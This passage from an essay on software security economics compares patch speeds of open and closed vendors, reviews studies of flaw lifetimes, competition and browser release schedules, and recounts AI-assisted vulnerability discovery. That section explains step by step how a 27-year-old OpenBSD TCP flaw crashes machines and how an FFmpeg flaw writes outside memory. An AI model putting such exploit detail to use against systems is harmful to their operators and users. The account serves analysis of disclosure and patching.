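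| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 | 90% |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% |

In this comparison, the open-source Linux project fixed flaws more than three times as fast as Microsoft, and Mozilla, also open source, was faster than Apple, Microsoft and Oracle. Google makes both open and closed products, so it belongs to neither group.

Linux's figure understates how long its users wait, because it most likely counts only the time until the kernel project releases a fix. Distributors and phone makers must still pass the fix on, which took months in Android's case, whereas Microsoft's fixes go straight to its customers. Some of Microsoft's delay also comes from its monthly patch schedule, as Schoen suspected.

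Phones and browsers allow closer comparisons. Apple took 70 days on average to fix flaws in the closed iOS, while Samsung and Google each took 72 for their versions of the open Android, though the Android figures rest on only 16 flaws. Three browsers have open engines, so Schoen could see when a fix entered the public code and when it reached users:

| Browser or engine | Days from report to public fix | Days from public fix to release | Total |
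|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Firefox | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| WebKit (Apple) | 12 | 61 | 73 |

WebKit's developers wrote fixes quickly, but Apple took two more months to ship them because it bundled them with updates to the whole operating system. During that time, attackers could read the fixes but users could not install them. Mozilla holds a fix back from its public code until a release is near, which shortens this period of exposure but lengthens the time before the fix appears. The source code was open in each case, so the differences in delay came mostly from the release schedules.

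The average time to fix flaws reported by Project Zero fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021 across all vendors. Microsoft's average fell from 85 to 76 and Linux's from 32 to 15, though Linux had only five flaws in 2021. Since open and closed vendors both improved, the cause was more likely something they shared. Schoen suspected that deadlines had become standard practice and that vendors had learned from each other. The samples are small, and each researcher chose what to examine, so a change of targets could also have moved the averages. Vendors may also treat Project Zero's reports as more urgent than others, because the team will publish the flaw if they miss the deadline.

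### Do many eyes find flaws?

Eric Raymond gave open source its best-known security argument: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that anyone can read the code, so someone will soon spot each mistake. If he is right, flaws in open code should not last long. Elias Levy, who ran the Bugtraq list, replied in 2000 by asking whether anyone was actually reading the code.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD because its developers were unusually careful, so if flaws survived for years there, they would probably survive longer elsewhere. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998 after the project's big audit. For each of the 140 flaws reported over the next seven and a half years, they searched old copies of the code for the release that introduced it.

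Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in version 2.3, and half of those took at least 961 days (2.6 years) to be found. The true figure is higher because the estimate starts from the release of version 2.3, although much of its code was older, and could not include flaws that nobody had yet found.

Ozment and Schechter also found that OpenBSD was improving. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. A statistical model from reliability engineering estimated that people had found about two-thirds of them, which would leave roughly 40 in the code. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) had found no clear decline in the rate of discovery in three of four systems, two of them closed (Windows NT and Solaris) and one open (FreeBSD). If people keep finding flaws at the same rate for years, reviewing the code is not depleting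 them. Ozment and Schechter had better dates than Rescorla, but they could not measure how hard people were looking. Reports may fall because fewer flaws remain or because fewer people are searching, as OpenSSL's quiet years before Heartbleed showed.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011.

| | OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | Firefox, 2011–2020 |
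|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 263 | 1,630 |
| Median lifetime | 477 days | 308 days |
| Lifetime that one flaw in ten exceeded | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |

OpenBSD's median is lower than in the earlier study partly because the researchers dated each flaw from the latest change to the faulty lines, which makes flaws look younger. Firefox's flaws came to light sooner, which fits Raymond's argument, since far more people use and test Firefox. But part of the gap comes from Firefox's shorter study period, because nine years of data cannot include a flaw that lasted ten. Firefox also had almost ten times as many known flaws per line of code, but extra users and Mozilla's bug bounty both raise that count, so it is not a reliable measure of how careful Mozilla's programmers were.

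Neither study can show whether closed code does better, because outsiders cannot trace a flaw through the old source code of Windows. They do show that too few people were reviewing the open-source code, even in a project famous for reading its own code.

### What an AI model found in old code

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, holding back a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In the searches described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with the riskiest. Another copy then checked each report to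 weed out trivial ones.

The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD and had lasted 27 years. It lay in the code for TCP, the protocol that splits data into numbered pieces and resends any that go missing. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver say which pieces have arrived, so that the sender keeps a list of the gaps. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker connects and reports having received a range of data. OpenBSD checks that the end of the range is sensible but not the start.
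2. The attacker sets the start about two billion positions away from the real data. TCP's numbers wrap round to zero after about four billion, like a clock passing twelve, so OpenBSD's way of comparing them fails at that distance.
3. OpenBSD concludes that the start comes both before the gap and after all the data received so far, which should be impossible.
4. It therefore deletes the only gap on the list and then tries to attach a new one to the entry it has just deleted. The machine crashes.

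An attacker could use this flaw to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted a connection, but not to take it over. The flaw was in the code for nearly the whole period that Shi and colleagues studied, but it isn't in their figures because nobody had found it. The search that uncovered it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

A second flaw was in FFmpeg, the open-source program that many services use to process video. The program keeps a table of which part of a picture owns each small block of pixels, and uses the number 65,535 for blocks that no part owns. If an attacker makes a picture with 65,536 parts, the program treats the part numbered 65,535 as the owner of those blocks and writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when somebody rewrote the surrounding code. Human reviewers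 and fuzzers missed it for the next 16 years, although researchers have written whole papers on fuzzing programs of this kind. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

These finds count against a strong version of Raymond's claim, but they don't show that closed code is safer. The team found flaws in every major operating system and browser, including closed ones, and the model could also work out how closed programs behave without their source code. The model searched open code most because the source was available. Open projects may therefore benefit first from such searches, provided somebody pays for them and others fix the flaws.

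Fixing flaws has become harder than finding them. In April more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Most of the finds were only weeks old, and Anthropic had people check each serious report before sending it, so the figure does not show that vendors were slow. But a project that receives dozens of valid reports at once faces a higher cost for each quick patch. In the earlier illustration, if that cost rises fourfold to 3,600/t, the vendor with λ = 1/4 takes 120 days instead of 60. AI tools can lower the cost by writing patches, though a maintainer must still review them.

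Mozilla coped well with an early batch of 112 Firefox flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. It confirmed every one, and had fixed those in version 147's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' programs, by the time it released version 148. Mozilla has a paid security team and releases a new version every few weeks, whereas PHP's volunteers and few paid developers took ten weeks that autumn to release fixes for two flaws.

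## Did more competition make vendors patch faster?

Open-source vendors often patched faster than Microsoft, but that does not show whether they made other vendors patch faster. Researchers who have measured the effect of competition disagree. Arora and colleagues compared flaws shared by different numbers of rivals and concluded that competition brings patches sooner. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, followed web browsers for ten years and found that vendors patched faster when they had fewer competitors.

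### Flaws that several vendors share

The same vendor faces more direct rivals over some shared flaws than over others. Suppose a database company has to fix three flaws:

| Who else has the flaw | Pressure on the database company |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Its own customers' losses |
| Two makers of network routers | Those losses, plus the risk that a router maker patches first and so shows attackers the flaw |
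| Two other database companies | Both of those, plus the risk that customers compare the three companies and leave the slowest |

If the database company fixes the flaw it shares with the router makers faster than the flaw only it has, competition for customers cannot be the reason, because nobody replaces a database with a router. If it fixes a flaw it shares with two other database companies even faster, the extra speed points to direct rivalry, since the number of affected vendors is the same.

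The data, from 2000 to 2003, supported both effects. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, estimated their size in days. The risk that another affected vendor would reveal the flaw brought a patch forward by about 24 days, and competition from vendors of similar products brought it forward by 52. Vendors with larger sales also patched sooner, by about two and a half days for every extra 10 per cent. That makes sense, because a patch costs as much to write for a thousand customers as for a million. A challenger that took 10 per cent of an incumbent's sales could therefore delay the incumbent's patches by two or three days, but this is much less than the 52 days gained from competition.

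Rivalry may not account for all of the 52 days. Competitors often share a flaw because they share code, as Linux distributors do, and one fix can then serve them all. Each patch then takes less work, which speeds up patching even without pressure from rivals. The estimates also cover rivals of every kind, so they can't show whether an open-source rival puts more pressure on vendors than a closed-source one.

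More recent data suggest that fear of exposure speeds up patching only to a point. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affected the products of several organisations authorised to assign CVE numbers. In one group of these flaws, a median of 35 days separated the first product's patch from the last, and some gaps exceeded a year. *The Attack of the Clones* covers 80 flaws in code that two applications shared. The median gap between their patches was 11 days and the longest was 118. Attackers could study the first patch and use what they learned against the other application before it was patched. Many computers also received the patch for only one application, so a user could believe the problem was solved while a vulnerable copy remained.

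### Why a second browser might help more than a fifth

Jo counted only vendors in the same market as competitors, and chose browsers because they are free. A browser vendor earns its money from search engines that pay for the traffic, so it can't win users by cutting its price. In Jo's model users care only about security, everybody uses exactly one browser, and each of n firms chooses its level of security at the same time. Some users are loyal and never switch. The rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. A firm's profit is

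a × [b + (1 − B) × s/S] − φs²/2

where s is the firm's own security and S is the total for all firms. The firm's loyal users make up a share b of the market, and B is the share of users who are loyal to any firm. Each user brings in revenue a. The last term is the cost of security, in which φ (phi) is a cost factor and the square makes each improvement more expensive than the one before.

A little more security attracts users worth a(1 − B)(S − s)/S² and costs φs. The firm keeps improving until the two are equal:

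a(1 − B)(S − s)/S² = φs

If all n firms choose the same level, then S = ns and the left side becomes a(1 − B)(n − 1)/(n²s). Multiplying both sides by s, dividing by φ and taking the square root gives

s = √[(1 − B)(n − 1)a / (n²φ)]

The table gives the results for a/φ = 1 and no loyal users. The last column shows how much of the market a firm would gain by making its browser 1 per cent more secure if its rivals left theirs unchanged.

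| Firms | Security of each firm | Gain from 1 per cent more security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A monopolist spends nothing on security, because its users need a browser and have no alternative. The first challenger gives it a reason to spend. Later challengers weaken that incentive, since each firm has a smaller share of the market and a 1 per cent improvement increases that share by less. Even with eight firms, though, each browser is far more secure than the monopolist's.

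Zero is too extreme a prediction for a company like Microsoft, which was rebuilding Internet Explorer's defences for Windows XP Service Pack 2 while it still had almost the whole browser market. Jo's model assumes a monopolist with no other product to protect, but Microsoft also sold Windows, and a dangerous browser could damage Windows' reputation.

Loyal users weaken every vendor's incentive to invest in security. If three-quarters of users never switch (B = 0.75), every security figure in the table halves. The formula includes only the total share of loyal users, not each firm's own, so a challenger with no loyal users would choose the same level of security as the dominant firm. The model therefore doesn't predict that the dominant firm will be slower than its rivals, although Jo inferred that a dominant vendor, which is likely to have many loyal users, will invest less as its share grows.

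### Ten years of browser patches

Jo tested the model on 586 cases in which a browser vendor learned of a flaw and patched it between January 2007 and December 2016. The reports came through the Zero Day Initiative, iDefense and Google's Project Zero, which record when they notify a vendor. The average patch took 100 days. Jo counted a browser as a competitor if it accounted for more than 0.5 per cent of browser use.

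With one firm fewer in the market, a vendor patched about 5 days sooner. A second measure of competition, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares, so it rises when a few firms hold most of the market. A rise of 0.1 in this index went with a patch about 8.5 days sooner. The calculation also estimated the effects of several other things:

| Difference between two otherwise similar flaws | Patch time |
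|---|---|
| The flaw is one point more severe out of ten | About 5 days shorter |
| The vendor heard of it three months later | About 1.5 days shorter |
| The browser has an open-source engine | About 17.5 days shorter |
| The flaw became public early | About 49 days shorter |

The finding on competition is consistent with the idea that Firefox helped. The number of firms stayed between four and eight, and the data begin more than two years after Firefox 1.0. Jo therefore observed only the part of the model's curve where extra firms weaken the incentive to patch quickly. The data don't cover the change from one serious browser to two.

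Even within that range, the 586 cases provide less evidence than they appear to. The margin of error on the 5-day estimate runs from less than one day to about ten. Market shares were reported quarterly, so ten years of data give only 40 measurements of market concentration, however many flaws vendors patched. The calculation treated every flaw as separate evidence, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

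Most of the evidence also concerns Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the flaws, compared with 63 for Safari, 60 for Firefox and 32 for Chrome. (These add up to 596, so one of the counts must be slightly off.) The 5-day estimate therefore mostly reflects how Microsoft's patching speed changed as minor browsers rose above or dropped below 0.5 per cent of use. Microsoft's engineers had no obvious reason to notice when a minor browser crossed that threshold.

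The 17.5-day figure for open-source engines has the same weakness. Internet Explorer was the only one of the four browsers with a closed engine, so the figure compares Microsoft with the other three vendors. Anything peculiar to Microsoft, such as its monthly patch schedule, would show up as an effect of closed code. When Jo compared each vendor with Microsoft, Mozilla was about 24 days faster and Google 23. Apple's engine is open too, but it was only 10 days faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences between those three suggest that a vendor's own habits mattered at least as much as its licence.

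The figure for early publication is even less reliable, because a fast patch may cause early publication. The three programmes normally publish a flaw once the vendor has patched it. A flaw that Mozilla fixes in 40 days will therefore usually become public before a 90-day limit, and early publication will appear to have caused the quick patch. Jo also defined "early" in two ways, either by each programme's own deadline, which ranged from three to six months, or as 90 days for all of them. Every version of the calculation includes early publication as a variable, so the problem may also affect the estimates for competition.

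Jo estimates that patches sped up by about six days a year regardless of competition, which over the decade amounts to far more than the effect of losing a competitor or two. Dark Reading's *coordinated disclosure bug bounties help speed patches* reports a similar trend across the 50 most common programs on users' computers. Vendors had a patch ready within a day of publication for slightly more than 60 per cent of flaws in 2007 and more than 80 per cent in 2012. A research manager at Secunia, the firm that collected the figures, said vendors had made it easier for researchers to coordinate with them. Part of the rise must come from researchers waiting longer to publish. Jo allowed for a steady trend, but a sudden change, such as the start of Project Zero in 2014, could still distort Jo's comparison.

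Security may also affect competition, instead of the other way round. In the model in *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019), users' fear of malicious software can keep several platforms in business where one would otherwise take the whole market. *Malicious Agents and Enterprise Software* (Galbreth and Shor, 2010) uses Firefox's gains from Internet Explorer to illustrate how market share and security are connected. If slow patching drives users to other browsers, more browsers will pass the 0.5 per cent mark while the leader is slow. Jo's data would then show slow patches alongside many competitors, even if competition had not slowed any vendor's patching.

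### Was a dominant vendor slower?

Jo also concluded that a vendor patched more slowly when it held at least 40 or 50 per cent of the market. The evidence for this is weak. For the 40 per cent threshold, the ordinary regression gives a dominant vendor

42.5 − 8.9 × n

extra days, where n is the number of firms. With four firms, the dominant vendor is about 7 days slower than the others. With seven, which is close to the average in the data, it is about 20 days faster. Jo took the 42.5 as a sign that dominance slows a vendor, but on its own that number describes a market with no firms in it. Both numbers in the formula are also too uncertain to tell apart from zero.

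Jo's second method, a negative binomial regression, which suits counts such as days, did give statistically significant results. For the 40 per cent threshold, the results show the dominant vendor patching more slowly in a market of six firms or fewer and faster in one with seven or eight. But they also show vendors taking longer over severe flaws and getting slower as the years pass, the reverse of Jo's other results. These contradictions make the regression weak support for Jo's conclusion.

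The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same two conclusions. Eight of its ten years overlap with the earlier data, so it is not an independent check. It also leaves out the launch of Chrome in 2008, the only entry by a major challenger that the first version covered.

### Does it matter whether users pay?

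In the main recent theory, *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024), competition has opposite effects on the security of free and paid products. Two firms each choose what share of their vulnerabilities to fix, and an attack on a firm fails with that probability. Hackers then choose their targets, preferring products with many users. Some customers can judge security, and the rest ignore it.

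When customers pay, better security makes the firms' competition on price fiercer:

1. Every new customer makes a product a slightly more attractive target, so customers who understand security hesitate to crowd into the most popular one.
2. This hesitation means that a price cut wins fewer customers, and prices stay high.
3. If a firm improves its security, customers worry less about crowding. Price cuts then win more of them, and both firms lower their prices.
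4. Each firm expects this and spends less on security than it otherwise would.

A monopolist has no rival that might react to its security choices, and it can charge customers for the safety it provides. As long as customers value the product enough, it chooses the efficient level of security, which minimises the combined cost of attacks and prevention. Adding a second firm can therefore lower security. A third firm weakens this effect because each firm then has less influence on the others' prices.

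Vendors of free, advertising-funded products don't compete on price, so security becomes a way to win customers who understand it. Two such firms invest more in security than a monopolist would, and they may spend more than is efficient if each user brings in enough advertising revenue.

Suppose that every cost, loss and revenue in the model equals 1 and that half of the customers can judge security. The efficient choice is then to fix 60 per cent of vulnerabilities. Two advertising-funded firms fix about 54 per cent, and two firms that charge a price fix about 37 per cent. If all customers could judge security, the firms that charge would fix even fewer, 33 per cent, because more customers would be reluctant to join a product that many others use. This last result can reverse if better security brings new customers into the market as well as moving them between firms.

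De Cornière and Taylor called the evidence scant and mixed, citing both field studies. At first sight the studies even contradict the theory. Competition sped up patches in the sample that covers many software markets, where vendors had sales to lose, and seemed to slow them for free browsers. The conflict is smaller once the number of firms is taken into account:

| Firms in the market | Free products (Jo) | Paid products (de Cornière and Taylor) |
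|---|---|---|
| One | No investment | Efficient investment |
| Two | Highest investment | Too little investment |
| Three or more | Investment falls with each new firm | Investment can recover |

The bottom row may apply to both studies, since Jo's market always had at least four browsers and many of the markets in the older data had several vendors. The theories' predictions differ most for the arrival of a first challenger, which neither study observed.

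They are also hard to compare because both theories are about how safe a product is when customers choose it, while a patch repairs the product after the sale. A vendor that has already set its prices has less reason to fear that a quick patch will start a price war.

De Cornière and Taylor's results don't fit a paid, closed product competing with a free open-source one, because both firms in their model earn their money the same way. The incumbent might also open some of its own code. Fox School of Business' *Dynamics of Competition on Openness Strategies and Software Maintenance* summarises a model by Subodha Kumar and colleagues in which opening part of the code can be profitable when customers care about security and intellectual property, depending on how active the open-source community is. If the incumbent stays closed, the closest match is the model of Jaisingh and colleagues. It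 predicts that a free rival lowers spending on quality, but this may not hold for Oracle, which also competed with the closed databases of IBM and Microsoft.

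## Did open-source rivals set off races to ship?

The studies of competition measure how quickly vendors patch software that people already use. Competition can also affect how secure software is when it is released, because a firm trying to beat a rival to market may put off testing and protection. If open-source challengers caused such races, they could have lowered security norms even while vendors patched faster.

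### Why software firms release early

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, gave three reasons why software markets reward early entrants. A product is more valuable to each user when many others use it. The first copy is expensive to make and later copies cost almost nothing, so a price war drives prices towards zero. Customers who have bought other programs that depend on a product also find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a vendor that waits to perfect its product may be too late. Cynics blamed Bill Gates for the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", but Anderson thought it perfectly rational in many markets.

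The same economics can explain weak protection, because a new platform needs other companies to write programs for it, and security checks make those programs harder to write. Anderson used this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator privileges.

Cheap repair adds to the temptation. A car maker that finds a fault after the sale has to repair every car, while a software vendor writes one patch and copies it almost for free. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) is a model of this choice. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. A vendor can release now or test for another month. Each of its N customers would pay $2 more to have the product a month earlier, but would lose h dollars to its flaws. The vendor bears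 a share λ of those losses, as in the patch-time model described earlier, and the patches cost $300,000 to write however many customers there are. Releasing now pays if

N × (2 − λh) > 300,000

If h is $1 and the vendor bears all of it, the vendor releases now if it has more than 300,000 customers and otherwise keeps testing. A larger market favours an early, buggy release because the vendor can spread the cost of the same patches over more customers.

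Arora, Caulkins and Telang concluded that a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society. A monopolist keeps its price high and so sells to fewer people. If it has 200,000 customers but a lower price would have attracted a million, it keeps testing a product that the million would rather have now.

In the model in Arora and colleagues' 2003 working paper, when two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm spends more on patches, so its customers can still be better off.

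In the simplified version, the result can also reverse without a competitor when the vendor bears only a small share of the losses. With h at $3 and λ at 1/10, each customer loses more than the early release is worth, yet the vendor still releases early once it has about 176,000 customers. A patch also cannot recover stolen data.

### What a vendor can cut

Complaints that vendors move too fast can refer to frequent releases, skipped review or weak defaults, which do not always go together. A vendor may release a new version every six weeks and still review every change. It may also choose a weak default deliberately to make the product easier to adopt, as with MongoDB's open connections. Releasing less often would not have changed that default, and would have made users wait longer for a safer one.

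### Netscape against Microsoft

The best-known race in the software industry was between two closed-source browsers. Netscape released Navigator 1.0 in December 1994. Microsoft released four numbered versions of Internet Explorer between August 1995 and autumn 1997, and Netscape reached version 4 in June 1997. The two companies released their third versions within a week of each other in August 1996.

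Netscape's first serious security embarrassment came in September 1995, when Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, graduate students at Berkeley, took Navigator apart and worked out its secret method for choosing encryption keys. On Unix computers, it started from the time of day and the ID numbers of two running programs. An attacker with an account on the same machine could look up the IDs and see roughly when a connection opened, leaving about a million possible microseconds to try, which took less than a minute. Netscape soon corrected the code and started its bug bounty in October.

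Netscape wrote the faulty code before Microsoft had released any browser, so it cannot have been a hurried reply to Internet Explorer. Anderson's argument fits better, since Netscape was trying to establish itself before anyone else could. The failure was in review, because a cryptographer reading the code would probably have noticed how few possible starting points the keys had.

Brendan Eich wrote the first version of JavaScript, the language that lets web pages run programs, in about ten days in May 1995. Netscape wanted it in Navigator 2 and expected Microsoft to enter the market. Soon after Navigator 2 came out in early 1996, researchers showed that a script on one page could watch which pages the user visited next. Netscape restricted scripts in updates that year, and browsers still stop a script from one site from reading another site's pages. But nobody could remove some oddities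 in the language itself, because websites had come to depend on them.

Microsoft deliberately chose a weak security design for ActiveX controls, which arrived with Internet Explorer 3. Java, a rival way of running programs in web pages, confined them to a restricted area. ActiveX gave them the user's full powers and relied on a digital signature, which identifies the publisher but does not show that the program is safe. In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain published a signed control that shut down the computer, and early in 1997 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, demonstrated one that could make a personal-finance program order a bank transfer. In exchange for the weaker security, developers could reuse components they had already written for Windows, which is the bargain Anderson described. Microsoft took ten years to turn most of the controls off by default.

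Netscape announced in January 1998 that it would publish its browser's source code, and did so on 31 March. It had already been losing users to Microsoft for more than a year, so open source cannot have started the race between them. Publishing the code did not speed up Netscape either, as its next major version came out in November 2000, more than three years after the previous one.

### Chrome's schedule and Firefox's reply

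An open rival probably did start a later race, over how often to release. In July 2010, Google's *Release Early, Release Often* announced that Chrome would have a new version about every six weeks, roughly twice as often as before. Until then, when a feature was late, Google's engineers had to rush it, delay the whole release, or switch it off and wait about three months. Under the new schedule, releases would go out on time and a late feature would wait about six weeks for the next release.

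Firefox 3.6 and Firefox 4 had each taken about a year or more. In March 2011, a week before Firefox 4 came out, Sayre asked Mozilla's developers to comment on a plan for much faster releases, *Proposed post-Fx4 rapid release process* (2011). The plan stated that "releases are not delayed to wait for a feature to stabilize" and that unstable features would be disabled. One developer pointed out that the quoted line sounded as if Mozilla would ship unstable features. Another asked what would happen to users' data if a feature they had been using was switched off. Firefox 5 came out that June, and new versions soon followed every six weeks.

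Mozilla denied that it was copying Google by planning faster Firefox releases. Johnathan Nightingale, Firefox's director of development, told Computerworld that "no one invented fast" (*Firefox follows Chrome lead, eyes faster releases*, 2011). He pointed to a feature that developers had finished in September but users would not get until March. Mozilla's chair, Baker (2011), also complained in *Rapid release process* that new capabilities had sometimes waited nearly a year. But an analyst told Computerworld that Mozilla was clearly reacting to Chrome.

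Both accounts can be true. Mozilla had its own reasons for wanting faster releases, and Sayre wrote that the project had been discussing a fixed schedule for a while. But Mozilla adopted one only after Google had shown that such a schedule worked, and while Chrome was taking users from Firefox.

The race was mostly between products built from open code. Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer was still the most used browser, did not join in. It released version 9 in March 2011, version 10 in October 2012 and version 11 a year later. Openness mattered little to the race, because Mozilla copied a rival's release schedule and could have copied a closed rival's just as easily.

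Firefox released a new version every six weeks, but each batch of changes was tested for longer than that. Changes spent six weeks in each of three pre-release versions, which had about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before reaching the finished browser, which had more than 100 million. Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, therefore put the shortest route to ordinary users at 18 weeks.

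### Did Firefox become less secure?

Mozilla accidentally created a good experiment. Companies complained that they could not test a new version of its browser every six weeks, and *Mozilla ponders long(er)-term support releases* (Needham, 2011) proposed a slower edition for them. From January 2012, Mozilla maintained this Extended Support Release alongside the ordinary one. Both started from the same code, but the slower edition received almost nothing except security fixes for a year.

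Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014), in *Moving Targets*, compared Firefox's ordinary edition with its slower one. Each ordinary release added an average of 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, so about a tenth of the browser changed every 42 days. If new code were much more dangerous than old code, the ordinary edition should have had far more vulnerabilities. From January 2012 to spring 2013 it had 465, against 420 in the slower edition. All but 45 affected both, so about 90 per cent were in old, shared code, and companies on the slower edition avoided few of the known flaws.

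Clark and colleagues suggested that constant change slowed attackers because they had to learn the new code before they could find flaws in it. Only five of the 45 flaws unique to the ordinary edition came from the version that was current when they became public. The evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker, because the data stopped in spring 2013 and Shi and colleagues later found that Firefox's flaws often take most of a year to surface. Clark and colleagues also counted published reports, not attacks, and a criminal who finds a flaw has no reason to report it.

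Clark and colleagues' before-and-after comparison looks less reassuring. People reported an average of 22 vulnerabilities every six weeks in the two years before the switch and 30 afterwards. Clark and colleagues did not consider this rise substantial, but their table treats some intervals of less than two weeks as full six-week periods. Using the actual dates, the average rose from about 21 or 22 to about 33, an increase of roughly half. Most of these flaws were in old code, so new features cannot explain most of the rise. More people may have been looking for flaws, especially after Mozilla raised its bounty in 2010.

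The evidence on ordinary bugs is mixed. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012) compared Firefox 3.6 and 4 with versions 5 to 9, using the crash reports Firefox sends to Mozilla and the bugs linked to those reports.

- Users reported about as many bugs per day after a rapid release as after a slow one, and the number of crashes a day was similar.
- When the rapid versions crashed, they did so sooner after the user had opened the browser.
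- The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to 6.
- Mozilla fixed a smaller share of the bugs that people reported during testing.

Fixes may have become faster partly because developers fixed the easier bugs first. Khomh and colleagues found in 2015 that developers pushed harder bugs into later releases, which would lower the median fix time even if nobody worked faster. Testers also reported many more bugs under the new schedule, which overwhelmed the people sorting them. The comparison covers only two versions from the old, slower schedule, and most crashes are not security problems, so it is weak evidence about attacks.

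Finished fixes also take time to reach users. Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on Integration Delay*, warned that rapid releases may not deliver fixes faster. Slow releases tended to clear the backlog first, while rapid ones gave priority to fixes from the current cycle.

### When fixes and features travel together

Faster releases need not lower security when a vendor ships features and fixes in the same updates, because users then get both sooner. A fix that is finished on a random day and ships only with the next version waits on average half the interval between releases, which is 21 days on a six-week schedule and seven on a two-week one, plus any time for testing. Vendors send out urgent patches separately, so faster releases help most with deeper protections that vendors cannot easily add to an old version.

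In Squarefree's *Rapid releases and security* (2011), Mozilla's Jesse Ruderman described a flaw that let web pages find out which sites a user had visited. Mozilla was the first to write a fix, but several other browsers shipped theirs sooner because Firefox 4 took so long. Ruderman also thought Mozilla's new rapid-release schedule had improved review. Developers felt less pressure to push in half-finished features before a deadline, the security team no longer had twenty reviews to do in one month, and asking for a feature to wait caused less argument when the delay was only six weeks.

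Ruderman worried mainly about the delay between a security fix becoming public and its release. Mozilla put security patches into its public code so that volunteers could test them, but the patches then took 12 to 18 weeks to reach ordinary users. Ruderman proposed keeping them private until three weeks before a release.

Users also moved to new versions faster. Khomh and colleagues found that older versions' share of crash reports fell below half within three weeks of Firefox 8's release, compared with seven to nine weeks after Firefox 3.6 and 4 came out. But almost a fifth of users stayed on an old version for a long time, many of them in companies.

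### Down to two weeks

The browser makers have shortened their schedules twice since then:

| Time between releases | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Announced July 2010 | 2011 |
| Four weeks | 2021 | Early 2020 |
| Two weeks | 8 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

Firefox moved to a four-week release cycle before Chrome did. Mozilla's *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (2019) attributed the change to requests to bring features to market sooner. Google was first to announce a two-week cycle, in March 2026. Mozilla announced its own in July, but Firefox made the change a week before Chrome.

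This time security was one of the main reasons for shortening release cycles. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) wrote in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that AI tools and outside reports were producing more patches for Chrome, and that shorter cycles leave attackers less time to study a public fix before users receive it. They named Microsoft and Brave among the vendors making the same change. Mozilla was already struggling to fit its fixes into a monthly schedule. In May, Meehan (2026) announced in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that Firefox would get weekly updates between main versions, and Firefox 152 needed six of these updates.

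The strain falls partly on volunteers. According to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026), support questions rise by an average of 30 per cent in the first ten days after a release. Moving from a four-week to a two-week schedule cuts the quieter period before the next release from 18 days to four. Mozilla warned its contributors about burnout and said translators might also come under more pressure.

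Companies that want more time can still use a version of Chrome that changes every eight weeks. In 2011, some companies asked Mozilla for a slower Firefox, partly because they feared running old versions without security fixes. Google now tells companies that the two-week version of Chrome is the most secure and that most of their staff should use it.

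## How far does the software record apply to open-weight AI?

Browser makers can release every two weeks because each new version replaces the last one on users' computers. The developer of an open-weight AI model cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model. Most developers that publish weights keep their training data private, and often their training code too.

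### The letter of July 2026

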